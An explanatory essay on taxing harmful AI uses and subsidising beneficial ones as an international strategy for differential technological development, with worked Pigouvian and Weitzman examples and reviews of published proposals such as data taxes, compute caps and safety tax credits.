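# Taxing and subsidising AI uses by social value: differential technological development as an international strategy

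## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Differential taxation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposal for governing AI across borders. Countries would commit to tax uses of AI that harm society, subsidise uses that benefit it, and spend part of the revenue on making AI safe. A use would be taxed more heavily the more it harms third parties, and subsidised if they benefit from it.

Governments would sort AI uses by their effect on society, put a monetary value on each effect and agree to apply the resulting schedule of taxes and subsidies. Each government would then write the taxes into its own law, collect them from the companies that develop, sell or use the systems, and pay subsidies or grant tax credits for beneficial uses. Part of the revenue would fund safety research and public bodies that test AI systems and enforce rules on them. For example, a service that mass-produces persuasive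 messages under false names might face a heavy tax, and an ordinary customer-service chatbot little or none. A system that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences would receive a subsidy.

The agreement between countries is meant to limit leakage, which happens when a taxed activity moves to a place that does not tax it. If only one country taxed a harmful use, it could lose the business and still suffer the harm, since a fraud tool works just as well from abroad.

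Supporters claim that the scheme would slow risky capabilities without giving up useful ones, because a company that expects a heavy tax on selling a dangerous use has less reason to build it, while harmless applications stay cheap. They also claim that it would pay for safety. Public oversight of AI now depends largely on yearly budgets. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that the US Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body for AI testing and standards, and argues that a tax on the sector would be a steadier source.

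Critics raise several objections:

- Nobody can put a reliable price on many of the harms, least of all on a small chance of catastrophe.
- The same model can serve a harmful purpose or a beneficial one, often in answer to the same request, so a tax authority cannot tell the uses apart.
- Countries have reason to stay out, because a country without the tax attracts the business that others drive away.
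- A profitable company may treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before.
- The danger may lie in building a powerful model at all, in which case a tax on its uses comes too late.
- Companies will lobby over the schedule, and the rates may end up tracking influence more closely than harm.
- Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so the spending could speed up what the tax slows.

### Differential technological development

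The scheme's aim is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as an effort to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards other technologies create.

Bostrom arrived at differential technological development by considering the limits of bans. He argued that in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop any feasible technology that promises large profits, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could destroy humanity if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the natural environment. Governments can still influence how fast technologies arrive and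 in what order, and Bostrom wanted defences in place before the means of attack spread. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages that a forum summary, *Differential technological development*, reproduces. He granted that humanity may eventually obtain every important capability if research continues. But he argued that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Governments can change all of these through research funding and "other policy instruments", which would include taxes.

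A footnote in the same book explains why countries would have to act together. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit B to the country that develops it but does a larger total harm H to everybody. If each country believes that another will develop it anyway, each expects H whether or not it holds back, so it may as well take B. A commitment that binds all the likely developers could prevent H.

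In 2019 Bostrom reworded the definition to stress existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the strategy a year later in *The Precipice*, arguing that when a risky technology is too hard to prevent, it may still be possible to speed up the development of protective ones.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, gave the idea a more modest and more usable form. They start from one specific risk and look across a portfolio of technologies for changes in timing that would reduce it, much as earlier progress on low-emission energy reduces climate damage. The method requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to have some means of speeding it up or delaying it. They found that both are "sometimes viable". They said the article was, to their knowledge, the first in the academic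 literature to set out the principle comprehensively.

*Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Anders Sandberg that builds on the joint paper he co-wrote, describes three kinds of technology that deserve speeding up. Safety technologies modify the risky thing itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies leave it as it is and reduce the damage. Substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does. These categories provide a first list of candidates for support under a scheme of taxes and subsidies. Sandberg's example of solar power also suggests how support can build on itself, since the price of solar modules has dropped by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped.

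In the chapter, Sandberg finds the principle least reliable for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. AI is one of these technologies, which is a reason to rate its particular uses or capabilities rather than AI as a whole. Differential taxation rates uses, while what the philosopher William MacAskill calls differential AI development rates capabilities.

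The scientist Michael Nielsen's close reading of Bostrom's definition, *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), shows how difficult the sorting can be. It discusses five technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways: nuclear forces able to strike back after an attack, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make war more likely, because a country that no longer feared retaliation would be freer to strike first. Some people regard geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, but in 2019 Bostrom listed some forms of it among the things not to develop. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early, since it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now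 count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, though he now thinks it at least plausible that such systems will be essential for it.

For a tax authority, this disagreement would become a dispute over whether to tax an activity or subsidise it. Rating uses rather than technologies settles some cases. For example, a tax schedule could treat giving a vaccine to everyone differently from withholding it from an enemy population. Rating uses does not settle the case of the missile shield, which has one use whose consequences are disputed. Nielsen thinks the judgement is often easy for current technology, such as flame-retardant building materials, but very hard for long-run effects. He recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators, which a schedule of tax rates would also need.

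### Externalities and the corrective tax

Nielsen also asks why markets provide some kinds of safety on their own. After the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, crashed three times within a year, it never really recovered commercially, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The danger was obvious and fell on the customer. He argues that markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure. He mentions in passing that general "safety taxes" could bring the market into line with differential technological development.

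Economists call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect. Arthur Pigou analysed them in 1920, using industrial smoke as a harmful example and the spread of knowledge as a beneficial one. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others.

A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose an AI service costs its supplier $10 a unit, competition holds the price at $10, and each unit does $4 of harm to outsiders, who must spend more on checks against fraud. At a price of P dollars, buyers take 20 − P million units, so at $10 they take 10 million. Some of those buyers value a unit at only $11 or $12, yet the cost to everyone together is $14. The corrective rate is

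tax per unit = social cost per unit − private cost per unit = $14 − $10 = $4.

With the tax, the price rises to $14 and sales fall to 6 million. The 4 million units no longer sold were worth $12 on average to their buyers but cost society $14 each, so society is $8 million better off.

Suppose a second service has the same cost and demand, but it finds and repairs software flaws, which gives other people who run the software protection worth $4 per unit. Its social cost is $10 − $4 = $6, so the same formula gives a tax of $6 − $10 = −$4, which is a subsidy of $4 per unit.

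| | Harmful use | Beneficial use |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost per unit | $10 | $10 |
| Effect on outsiders per unit | $4 harm | $4 benefit |
| Corrective rate per unit | $4 tax | $4 subsidy |
| Sales before | 10 million | 10 million |
| Sales after | 6 million | 14 million |
| Effect on the budget | +$24 million | −$56 million |

The bottom row casts doubt on the claim that the scheme would fund safety. The subsidy costs more than twice what the tax brings in, because the tax reduces sales and the subsidy increases them. The scheme would have money left over only if the market for harmful uses were much larger than the market for subsidised ones, or if governments paid less than the full corrective subsidy. Raising the tax helps only up to a point. A tax of $8 a unit brings in $16 million, and a tax of $10 brings in nothing because nobody buys.

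For a small chance of a very large loss, the corrective tax on each unit is the probability that unit adds multiplied by the loss. If each unit adds one chance in a trillion of a $4 trillion disaster, the tax is again $4. If the true chance is ten times higher, the tax should be $40, which would amount to a ban because no buyer in the example would pay it. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among AI's externalities because developers take the gains while the risk falls on everyone, including future generations. They also call its probability and expected size inherently speculative, so a tenfold error would be unsurprising.

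Where the tax is charged also matters. A taxed company can cut back the activity, switch to something less harmful or raise its prices, which also reduces demand. These responses work when harm grows with use, as it does with electricity consumption. When the harm comes from production and can't be undone, Faivre and Cen recommend charging the activity near its source. Their example is a powerful model released without safeguards. A tax on uses affects the development of such a model only indirectly, by lowering the profit its makers expect.

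### Who supplied which part

No single author appears to have set out the whole scheme. The idea of a tax rate that depends on harm goes back at least to the economist Wim Naudé. Futurism reported his suggestion that governments tax the developer of a superhuman AI according to how friendly the system is. He noted that a high enough rate would amount to nationalisation. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) combines corrective charges on unsafe AI with tax credits for buyers of products that have a safety certificate, modelled on tax breaks for energy efficiency. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah proposed incentives against particular problems, including false statements by AI systems and copyright infringement.

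Two proposals on an online forum combine slowing AI development with funding safety research. *Data Taxation* would tax the data that developers use for training, under a formula meant to discourage models that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) while sparing narrow, useful ones. Some of the revenue could go to safety research. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* would tax profits from AI and give grants to non-profit safety researchers.

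A reader of *Data Taxation* raised an objection that also applies to differential taxation. A uniform carbon tax fits the harm because a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times the damage of one. In AI, the first company to train a model of a new level of ability adds a great deal of risk, and later companies that train similar models add less. The example above instead assumed that every unit does $4 of harm. If the reader is right, no constant rate can be correct for frontier development.

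The commitment between nations has the least precedent in earlier work. Bostrom's argument about B and H gives a reason for such a commitment, and an appendix to his 2002 paper comes close to describing the mechanism. In it, he imagines a far future in which competition eliminates activities that people value but that give no advantage. He writes that society could protect these activities by taxing those who do not engage in them, but that societies without the tax would outcompete those with it, so the policy needs coordination at the highest level. He did not connect this idea with his remarks on dangerous technologies a few pages earlier.

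### Bans, compute caps and robot taxes

A ban or pause forbids an activity no matter how much people value it. A tax lets the activity continue when its value exceeds the harm it does to society, which is an advantage when the harm is moderate but a weakness when a single occurrence would be a disaster. Bostrom's objection that people will evade bans also applies to heavy taxes. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, and compares them to a door lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

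Sandberg's survey of past attempts at bans suggests that they hold best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides. Frontier AI needs such infrastructure, but many people want it. The survey also gives a reason to doubt that governments will tax according to social harm. North American authorities taxed and regulated margarine heavily, and Canada prohibited it from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for these measures.

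Taxes and restrictions can also work together. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that a pause does not add the most time at the stages of AI development where time matters most. felipecalerof instead proposes adjustable limits on the computing power that companies devote to research, plus a tax on deploying models above a given level of capability.

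A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that compute is attractive to control because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. But a simple cap applies equally to two projects with the same number of chips, even if one designs vaccines and the other designs cyberattacks, and a small specialised model with a dangerous ability may stay below the limit. The paper treats caps as a means of enforcement and separately discusses steering compute towards beneficial projects, which is closer in spirit to differential taxation.

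Advocates of a robot tax instead want to protect workers, or to make up for the wage taxes that governments lose when machines replace employees. South Korea's measure, commonly described as the first robot tax, concerned a tax credit for investment in automation. A robot tax would apply to a medical system that replaces staff and saves lives, but not to a hacking tool that replaces nobody. The two approaches can overlap. Faivre and Cen hold that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, but that mass displacement may impose costs on other people through weaker consumer demand and higher welfare spending. Differential taxation would count those costs as one harm among others and weigh them against any good the same system does.

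## Published designs for the taxes and subsidies

Differential taxation would need a list of AI uses with a tax or subsidy rate for each, and none of the published designs includes one. The 2023 data tax and felipecalerof's plan would charge companies for developing powerful models. MacAskill proposes combining legal limits with rewards, and Eyal and Arbel would use the tax code mainly to reward safety.

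### The decisions behind an AI tax

Faivre and Cen divide the design of an AI tax into separate decisions, beginning with its purpose. A government may want to discourage a harm, redistribute the gains from AI or pay for oversight, and every later choice depends on which it wants.

The base of a tax meant to discourage a harm should be the harmful activity itself, or the closest thing to it that officials can check against records. The taxpayer must also still be able to cut back whatever is taxed. Companies respond to the exact quantity that the law taxes, so a charge on the electricity a data centre uses encourages efficiency, while a charge on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. Likewise, a credit based on how much an AI company pays artists favours a few large licensing deals, and one based on how many artists it pays favours many small ones.

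The law then has to name a taxpayer, who owes the money, and a remitter, who sends it to the government. A cloud company could remit a tax that its customers owe, as a shop does with sales tax. Choosing the taxpayer is difficult because most AI products pass through several companies. If a government taxed every form of training, a small company that adapts somebody else's model would have to pay. Faivre and Cen warn that the company might use the model unadapted, even where adapting it would do good.

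A rate can be a fixed sum per unit, such as dollars per kilowatt-hour, or a percentage of a price. It can rise in steps or start only above a threshold. A corrective rate has to match the harm, whereas a tax meant only to fund oversight need only cover the oversight budget. Thresholds spare small companies but give larger ones a reason to reorganise to stay just below them. Exemptions and credits allow finer distinctions but add definitions that can be disputed. Earmarking the revenue prevents a legislature from spending it on something unrelated to AI, but makes the money hard to redirect when needs change.

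### A tax on training data and model size

To spare narrow models, the designers of the 2023 data tax rejected a flat fee per byte of training data. Such a fee would make it ruinously expensive to count the commonest English words on the internet, which endangers nobody, and it would penalise medical imaging and genomics, which rely on large datasets. Their tax therefore depends on the size of the model as well as the amount of data:

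tax = Φ(P, D₁) − Φ(P, D₀)

Φ(P, D) = γ × P × D − T, or zero if that is negative

P is the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. D₀ is the data, in bytes, used in earlier training, and D₁ is the total after the new training. The price γ (gamma) varies by type of data, and T is a threshold below which nobody pays.

The designers found γ by working backwards from a target. They took ChatGPT to have 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, and supposed that the tax on it should be $1 billion, about 200 times their figure for the cost of the training run. With no threshold,

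γ = $1 billion ÷ (175 billion × 45 trillion) ≈ $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶.

At the same price, a skin-cancer model with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents.

The subtraction in the formula stops a company from avoiding the tax by feeding in its data in small batches, because the payments for the batches add up to the tax on the whole. The designers also considered making the tax grow exponentially with model size. That would leave small models almost untouched and make large ones unaffordable, but it would only work if somebody knew how large a dangerous model has to be. Suppose the tax on a dangerous model is $1 trillion, and a discovery then halves the number of parameters such a model needs. A linear tax would still be $500 billion, which nobody would pay, but a steep exponential tax might be only $1 million.

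In practice the formula puts little or no tax on small models, but some narrow models are large. At the text price, a hypothetical genomics model with 7 billion parameters and a terabyte of data would owe about $890,000. A lower γ for genomic data would reduce that tax, but it would equally reduce the tax on a model built to design pathogens. The tax also depends only on what goes into training, so a company that finds a better training method can train a more capable model for the same tax until somebody raises γ.

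Anyone who trains a model would pay the tax. Operators of the servers used for training would have to keep usage logs for at least a year so that inspectors could check the amounts. An international body, perhaps under the United Nations, could adjust the constants. The designers suggest spending the money on a basic income, AI safety research or transfers to poorer countries. They concede that companies with existing large models would gain an advantage, because the tax cannot be applied retroactively. One reader objected that followers add less risk than leaders, and proposed taxing a new model only if it exceeded some fraction of the leading model's size, so that a given size would become tax-free once a rival had trained something much bigger.

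### Restricting research compute

felipecalerof also wants a way to slow general AI, but would charge for research as a whole. Final training runs take up only about 10% of the compute that an AI company spends on R&D, according to an estimate that rests mainly on one company in one year. Much of the rest goes on experiments, which produce most of the better methods that a tax on data would miss.

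felipecalerof's plan sets a hard cap on the total R&D compute that each company may use in a year. Below the cap, a tax starts at a threshold high enough to exempt small companies and rises more and more steeply. A separate cap limits any single training run, so that a company cannot use its whole allowance on one model. A company can get a higher R&D cap with an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. felipecalerof intends the caps to address dangers that might arrive suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, and the tax to address harms that grow gradually.

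Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute, the tax starts at 40 units, and a company owes $1 million times the square of its units above 40. A company at 60 units would owe $400 million, one at 80 would owe $1.6 billion, and one at the cap would owe $3.6 billion. If the company at the cap split into two companies with 50 units each, each would owe $100 million. The total bill would fall by 94%, and the pair would have twice the original allowance. felipecalerof therefore wants the rules to add up the compute of related companies.

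Officials would count all computing operations, including those in failed runs. They could roughly check a company's figure by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the compute it owns. A dishonest company might still label research as customer service. The cap on single runs helps against this because a large training run is harder to disguise than many small experiments. Some activities are hard to classify even for an honest company. Using models to generate synthetic training data would count as R&D if it benefits the company's research and the company controls the computing.

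felipecalerof gives no figures for the caps or rates, and leaves them to a central body that would tighten or loosen them as evidence came in. Because officials react slowly, some changes could happen automatically when a measure crossed a set level. The tax would weaken over time, since companies will pay more for compute as research becomes more productive. felipecalerof counts this partly as an advantage, because it relieves some of the overhang that builds up behind a fixed cap.

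A second tax would fall on the use of finished models, at a rate that rises with a model's capability. It is meant to slow job losses, on the assumption that powerful systems tend to replace workers and weaker ones tend to help them. felipecalerof prefers it to a flat token tax, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) define in *Position* as a usage-based surcharge on running a model, collected at the point of sale. A flat charge would fall equally on systems that help workers. felipecalerof would switch to a flat rate if replacement turned out to depend on the amount of use instead of capability, and would have no tax if AI replaced nobody. Officials have no simple measure of capability on which to base the rate. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how high the rate can go, because businesses would switch to them if the tax were too high.

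The revenue could pay for measures that help society adapt, though the plan does not earmark it. Neither tax depends on a model's purpose, so a company developing a model for vaccine research would pay the same as one developing a model for hacking if both used the same amount of compute. Safety experiments would use up the same allowance as capability experiments, so the plan rewards safety work only through the higher cap.

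### Legal limits with rewards for useful AI

MacAskill would restrict some AI development according to its purpose, using law where the other designs use taxes. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which he calls work in progress, he proposes giving an international project the sole right to carry out certain training runs. These are runs that both exceed a set amount of computing and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or at another potentially catastrophic technology such as engineered pathogens. The proposal would not limit the size of a cancer-screening model, whereas the data tax would be heavy for one above a certain size.

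He singles out research automation because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all the work of improving AI, which would leave little time to deal with any other danger. Governments could license companies to do large training runs on condition that they avoid research automation, or could outlaw the forbidden systems. Few companies can afford runs of this size, so inspectors could test models at intervals during training and even work inside the companies. Penalties would range from losing the right to train models to prison.

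MacAskill thinks this can work without a precise definition of the forbidden capabilities, as the law against financial fraud does. A vague definition would be a bigger problem for a tax, because a company needs to know what it owes when it files its return, whereas a court can decide after the event whether a company broke the law. Software engineering is the hardest capability to classify, because companies sell it to ordinary customers and it is also a large part of machine-learning research.

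The rewards go to what he calls "artificial wisdom", AI that helps people cope with rapid change. His examples are systems for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding agreements that benefit all sides, and teaching decision-makers quickly about new technology. He wants these systems to become superhuman in their narrow fields before more dangerous AI systems arrive.

Governments could pay for socially valuable AI systems with grants, prizes or advance market commitments, or build them as part of the international project. With a grant, the government bears the risk of failure because it pays before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, whereas an advance market commitment puts that risk on the developer. For example, governments might promise $500 million for access to a forecasting system that beats a panel of experts by a stated margin on a stated test. They would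 pay nothing if nobody built one, but they would get poor value if a developer found a way to pass the test without forecasting well.

Governments would pay for these rewards, and the legal limits would raise no money. Under differential taxation, a tax on frontier research could fund the rewards.

MacAskill also gives reasons countries outside the project might accept it. They would have access to many advanced capabilities, so they would have less need to build rival industries. Some capabilities are also useful even in an adversary's hands, such as AI that finds treaties both sides would sign. He acknowledges that the limits might not cover every dangerous capability, and that outsiders might retrain a permitted model until it gained a forbidden one. A tax schedule would have the same problem, because a buyer could turn a subsidised model into a heavily taxed one.

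### Tax credits and penalties for safety

In *Racing to Safety*, the 2026 law-review version of Eyal and Arbel's proposal, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The abstract of the 2025 version, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), lists four mechanisms: rewards for safety research, credits for consumers who buy safe AI, escalating tax penalties for non-compliance, and public safety research funded by the penalty revenue.

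The tax scholar Doron Narotzki describes the details in a review. Companies would receive tax credits or faster deductions for safety spending that the tax authority can verify, such as testing against attacks, research to make systems behave as intended, and tools for interpreting a model's decisions. Buyers would receive a credit for systems that meet standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company that deployed a system with preventable risks would pay a surcharge. The government could also take back a company's safety incentives if its system later failed badly. The penalties would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks.

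The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives a possible rate for the research credit of 25% of qualifying spending, so a company that spent $40 million would save $10 million in tax. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that, to qualify, a company must spend more on security research than it did the year before and publish the findings. Publication matters because a safety method does more good if rivals can copy it. The spending condition denies the credit to a company whose budget doesn't grow, even if that budget is already large.

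Eyal and Arbel model their research credit on the US tax credit for drugs against rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He sees the same problem in AI. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured, but the team got only 1% to 2%.

Between 2025 and 2026 the design moved away from taxes. The law-review version lists three mechanisms and no longer counts penalties as a separate one, although the government would still take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel relies on rewards: research credits, consumer credits, advantages in government procurement and a presidential medal for safety breakthroughs. He chose rewards because US policymakers see AI as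 a race with China and resist anything that looks like a burden on American companies, and credits don't require companies to slow down.

That makes the design easier to enact but drops half the purpose of differential taxation, because credits for safety research leave capability research as profitable as before. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel present this as a strength. Most of the money would also have to come from general taxation, since taking back benefits can recover little more than the government gave out.

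Arbel suggests a consumer credit of, say, 10% per token for AI systems with a rigorous safety certificate, so a business with a $1 million bill would save $100,000. The credit would give certified systems an advantage over uncertified ones, but it would also make AI cheaper overall and so increase its use. A matching tax on uncertified systems would preserve the advantage without subsidising AI use overall.

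The credit could influence foreign developers without a treaty. According to Arbel, Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned their products to qualify for US energy-efficiency incentives. A large country's credit could similarly influence AI products that foreign developers want to sell there, but not models they never sell there, such as those built for military use or fraud.

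The main difficulty is distinguishing safety research from ordinary development, since many safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable. Arbel replies that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense. This addresses the concern that the subsidy would fund extra capability research, but a company could still relabel testing it would have done anyway and collect the credit without improving safety. Detailed records would help, and Arbel points out that the US tax authority already has experience judging claims for research credits.

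### Matching each harm to a tax base

Faivre and Cen compare tax bases for different harms, and their clearest case of a harm that suits a tax is the pressure data centres put on local electricity and water. A tax on tokens or other use of a model would reach customers but miss the training of new models, and somebody would have to verify the counts. A tax on purchases of computing time would cover training too, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. A government could close that gap by taxing internal use, but it would have to charge per unit, because a company does not sell computing time to itself. A charge on the electricity and water that data centres use would cover all of these activities, and utilities already measure both. Its disadvantage is that AI developers and users would feel it only through higher prices.

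Governments lose payroll tax when AI replaces workers. They could put a payroll tax on AI, but nobody knows how to measure a machine's pay. Profits are easier to measure, but a tax on them has little to do with whether a company replaces workers. A charge on business use of AI is more closely tied to replacing workers, but it would also fall on companies that use AI to help their staff.

For catastrophic and biological risks from large dual-use models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits. They acknowledge that this tax does not distinguish good uses from bad ones or put a price on any particular harm. It would raise money from the companies that gain most from large models, and a government could spend that money on protection. But it would barely change which systems those companies build, since a company keeps the same share of its profits whether they come from medicine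 or from hacking tools. The tax would therefore do little to favour safer technologies over the dangerous ones that most concern supporters of differential technological development.

Faivre and Cen mention benchmark-based exemptions, under which a company would pay less tax if its system met a public standard for safety, fairness or privacy. Officials would have to update the standards and watch for systems that meet them without being any less risky.

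The proposal would leave some harms untaxed, because a tax on privacy violations or discrimination would suggest that a certain amount is acceptable as long as the company pays. On that view, a schedule of social value needs a category for uses that are illegal even if the company pays.

Any of these taxes also needs a rule for what counts as AI. Faivre and Cen suggest, among other options, applying the tax to any product that a company markets as AI. This rule is easy to apply and would discourage exaggerated claims, but it would do little about a dangerous system that a company uses only for its own research and never advertises.

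### An invented schedule for three uses

All the spending figures and rates in the following example schedule are invented. The schedule heavily taxes the compute that companies use for frontier R&D, because more capable models add to the risk of catastrophe. It lightly taxes office assistance, because this use strains electricity and water supplies. It subsidises AI that screens for infectious disease, because early detection protects people other than the patient.

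| | Frontier R&D | Office assistance | Disease screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays or receives | AI developer | Business customer | Hospital |
| Yearly spending before | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Rate | 25% tax | 2% tax | 20% subsidy |
| Yearly spending after | $80 billion | $98 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Effect on the budget | +$20 billion | +$2 billion | −$2.5 billion |

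The scheme brings in about $19.5 billion a year after paying the subsidy. Companies that do research on their own chips pay no market price for the computing, so the 25% rate would have to become a charge per hour of chip time. If an hour costs $2, the charge is 50 cents.

The scheme's revenue of $19.5 billion is small beside what the largest technology companies spend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists their plans for capital spending in 2026, as of October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The revenue would be less than 3% of the $720–740 billion total. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, and at that pace they spend as much as the scheme would raise in less than nine days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, includes a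 fifth company and puts the year's infrastructure spending at up to $828 billion.

These totals only indicate scale, because capital spending does not measure the amount of taxed research. Chips last for several years and serve customers as well as researchers, and some leading developers rent much of their compute from other companies.

Spending a tenth of the same revenue on oversight would provide almost $2 billion a year, nearly 200 times the most that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive for fiscal year 2026. A much smaller tax could therefore pay for a large expansion of public testing.

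Slowing frontier research is harder. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that capital spending at the four companies has nearly tripled in two years. That is growth of about 70% a year. If research compute grew at the same pace, the 20% cut in the table would delay it by only about five months. A longer delay would require a higher tax rate, or one that kept rising.

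A higher rate may bring in no more money, and Gordon and Patel add, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, that a tax that raises a lot probably does little to slow AI. In the example, the 25% tax removes $20 billion of research spending. If spending kept falling in proportion to the rate, a 100% tax would leave $20 billion of research and raise $20 billion, the same as the 25% tax. A government that compared only revenue would see no difference between the two rates, although the higher one would stop four-fifths of the research.

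The three uses also depend on one another. felipecalerof notes that revenue from AI products attracts investment, which pays for more research. In the example, the $98 billion that businesses spend on office assistance could help finance the $80 billion of frontier research, so the low rate on the harmless use would protect part of the funding for the dangerous one.

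## Economic theory on taxes, caps and bans

The published designs differ on whether a government should charge for a risky activity or limit its amount. The data tax relies on a price, MacAskill's proposal relies mainly on legal limits, and felipecalerof wants both. Economists studied the same choice for pollution long before AI. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) sets out when a price control does better than a quantity control.

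### When a tax beats a cap

A regulator with perfect knowledge could reach the same result with a tax or a cap. If a tax of $20 a unit would lead companies to choose the best amount of an activity, the government can set that tax or order that amount. Weitzman pointed out that both require the same information. The objection that nobody can price AI's harms therefore applies to caps as well as taxes, because an official who cannot price the harm of a large training run also cannot say how large a run to allow.

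The tools differ when the regulator is unsure what it costs companies to cut back. Under a tax, companies cut back until one more unit would cost them more than the tax, so a mistake about costs changes the amount of the activity. Under a cap, the amount stays the same and companies pay more or less than the regulator expected. Near the regulator's target, the gain to society from using a tax instead of a cap is

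advantage of the tax = σ²(c − b) ÷ 2c²

σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the cost of cutting one more unit, which measures how far that cost may be from the regulator's estimate. The slope c is how fast the cost rises as companies cut more. The slope b is how fast the harm from one more unit rises as the activity grows.

Suppose a government wants companies to cut a harmful use of AI by 10 million units. It expects cutting the last unit to cost companies $20 and prevent $20 of harm, so it can either set a tax of $20 per unit or order the cut. The true cost is equally likely to be $6 above or below the expected cost, so σ² is 36. Both slopes are in dollars per million units.

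| | Harm rises slowly | Harm rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of cost, c | 3 | 1 |
| Slope of harm, b | 1 | 3 |
| Best cut if costs are high | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
| Cut under the tax | 8 million | 4 million |
| Cut under the cap | 10 million | 10 million |
| Advantage of the tax | 36 × (3 − 1) ÷ 18 = $4 million | 36 × (1 − 3) ÷ 2 = −$36 million |

When harm rises slowly, the tax comes within half a million units of the best result, while the cap misses it by 1.5 million. When harm rises steeply, high costs lead the taxed companies to make less than half the cut society needs. Wrongly choosing the cap loses $4 million in the first case, but wrongly choosing the tax loses $36 million in the second. Weitzman noticed the same imbalance in the formula, and thought planners would often prefer to set quantities because this better avoids very bad mistakes.

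Many everyday harms of AI grow roughly in proportion to use. One more fraudulent message does about as much damage as the one before it, so b is close to zero and a tax does better than a cap. The case for a tax is stronger when many different companies are involved, because those that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. This advantage is smaller for frontier development, where a few companies use similar methods and their costs probably rise and fall together.

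Weitzman's examples of harm that rises steeply include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and the level of attack that just overcomes a defence. A model that enables amateurs to make a pandemic virus might cross a similar threshold. Further training would do little harm until a model reached that threshold, but the harm beyond it would be enormous.

That is a good argument for a cap if somebody knows roughly where the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 100 units of training compute, each unit has a 1% chance of crossing it. The expected harm per unit is then constant, so b is zero and the formula favours a tax. If evaluators learn that the threshold lies between 60 and 70, the expected harm per unit jumps at 60, and a cap just below that level makes sense. Caps therefore become more useful as tests for dangerous capabilities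 improve.

Two other features of AI favour a cap. First, companies will be most reluctant to hold back an unusually capable model, and such a model may also be unusually dangerous. Weitzman found that uncertainty about harm does not affect the choice on its own, but favours a cap when high costs and high harm go together. In the first column of the table, suppose each unit does $2 more harm whenever costs are $6 above the estimate, and $2 less whenever they are $6 below it. With high costs, the best cut is now 9 million units. The tax produces 8 million and the cap 10 million, so the tax no longer does better than the cap. Second, nobody knows how strongly AI companies would respond to a tax, and Weitzman showed that this kind of uncertainty also favours a cap.

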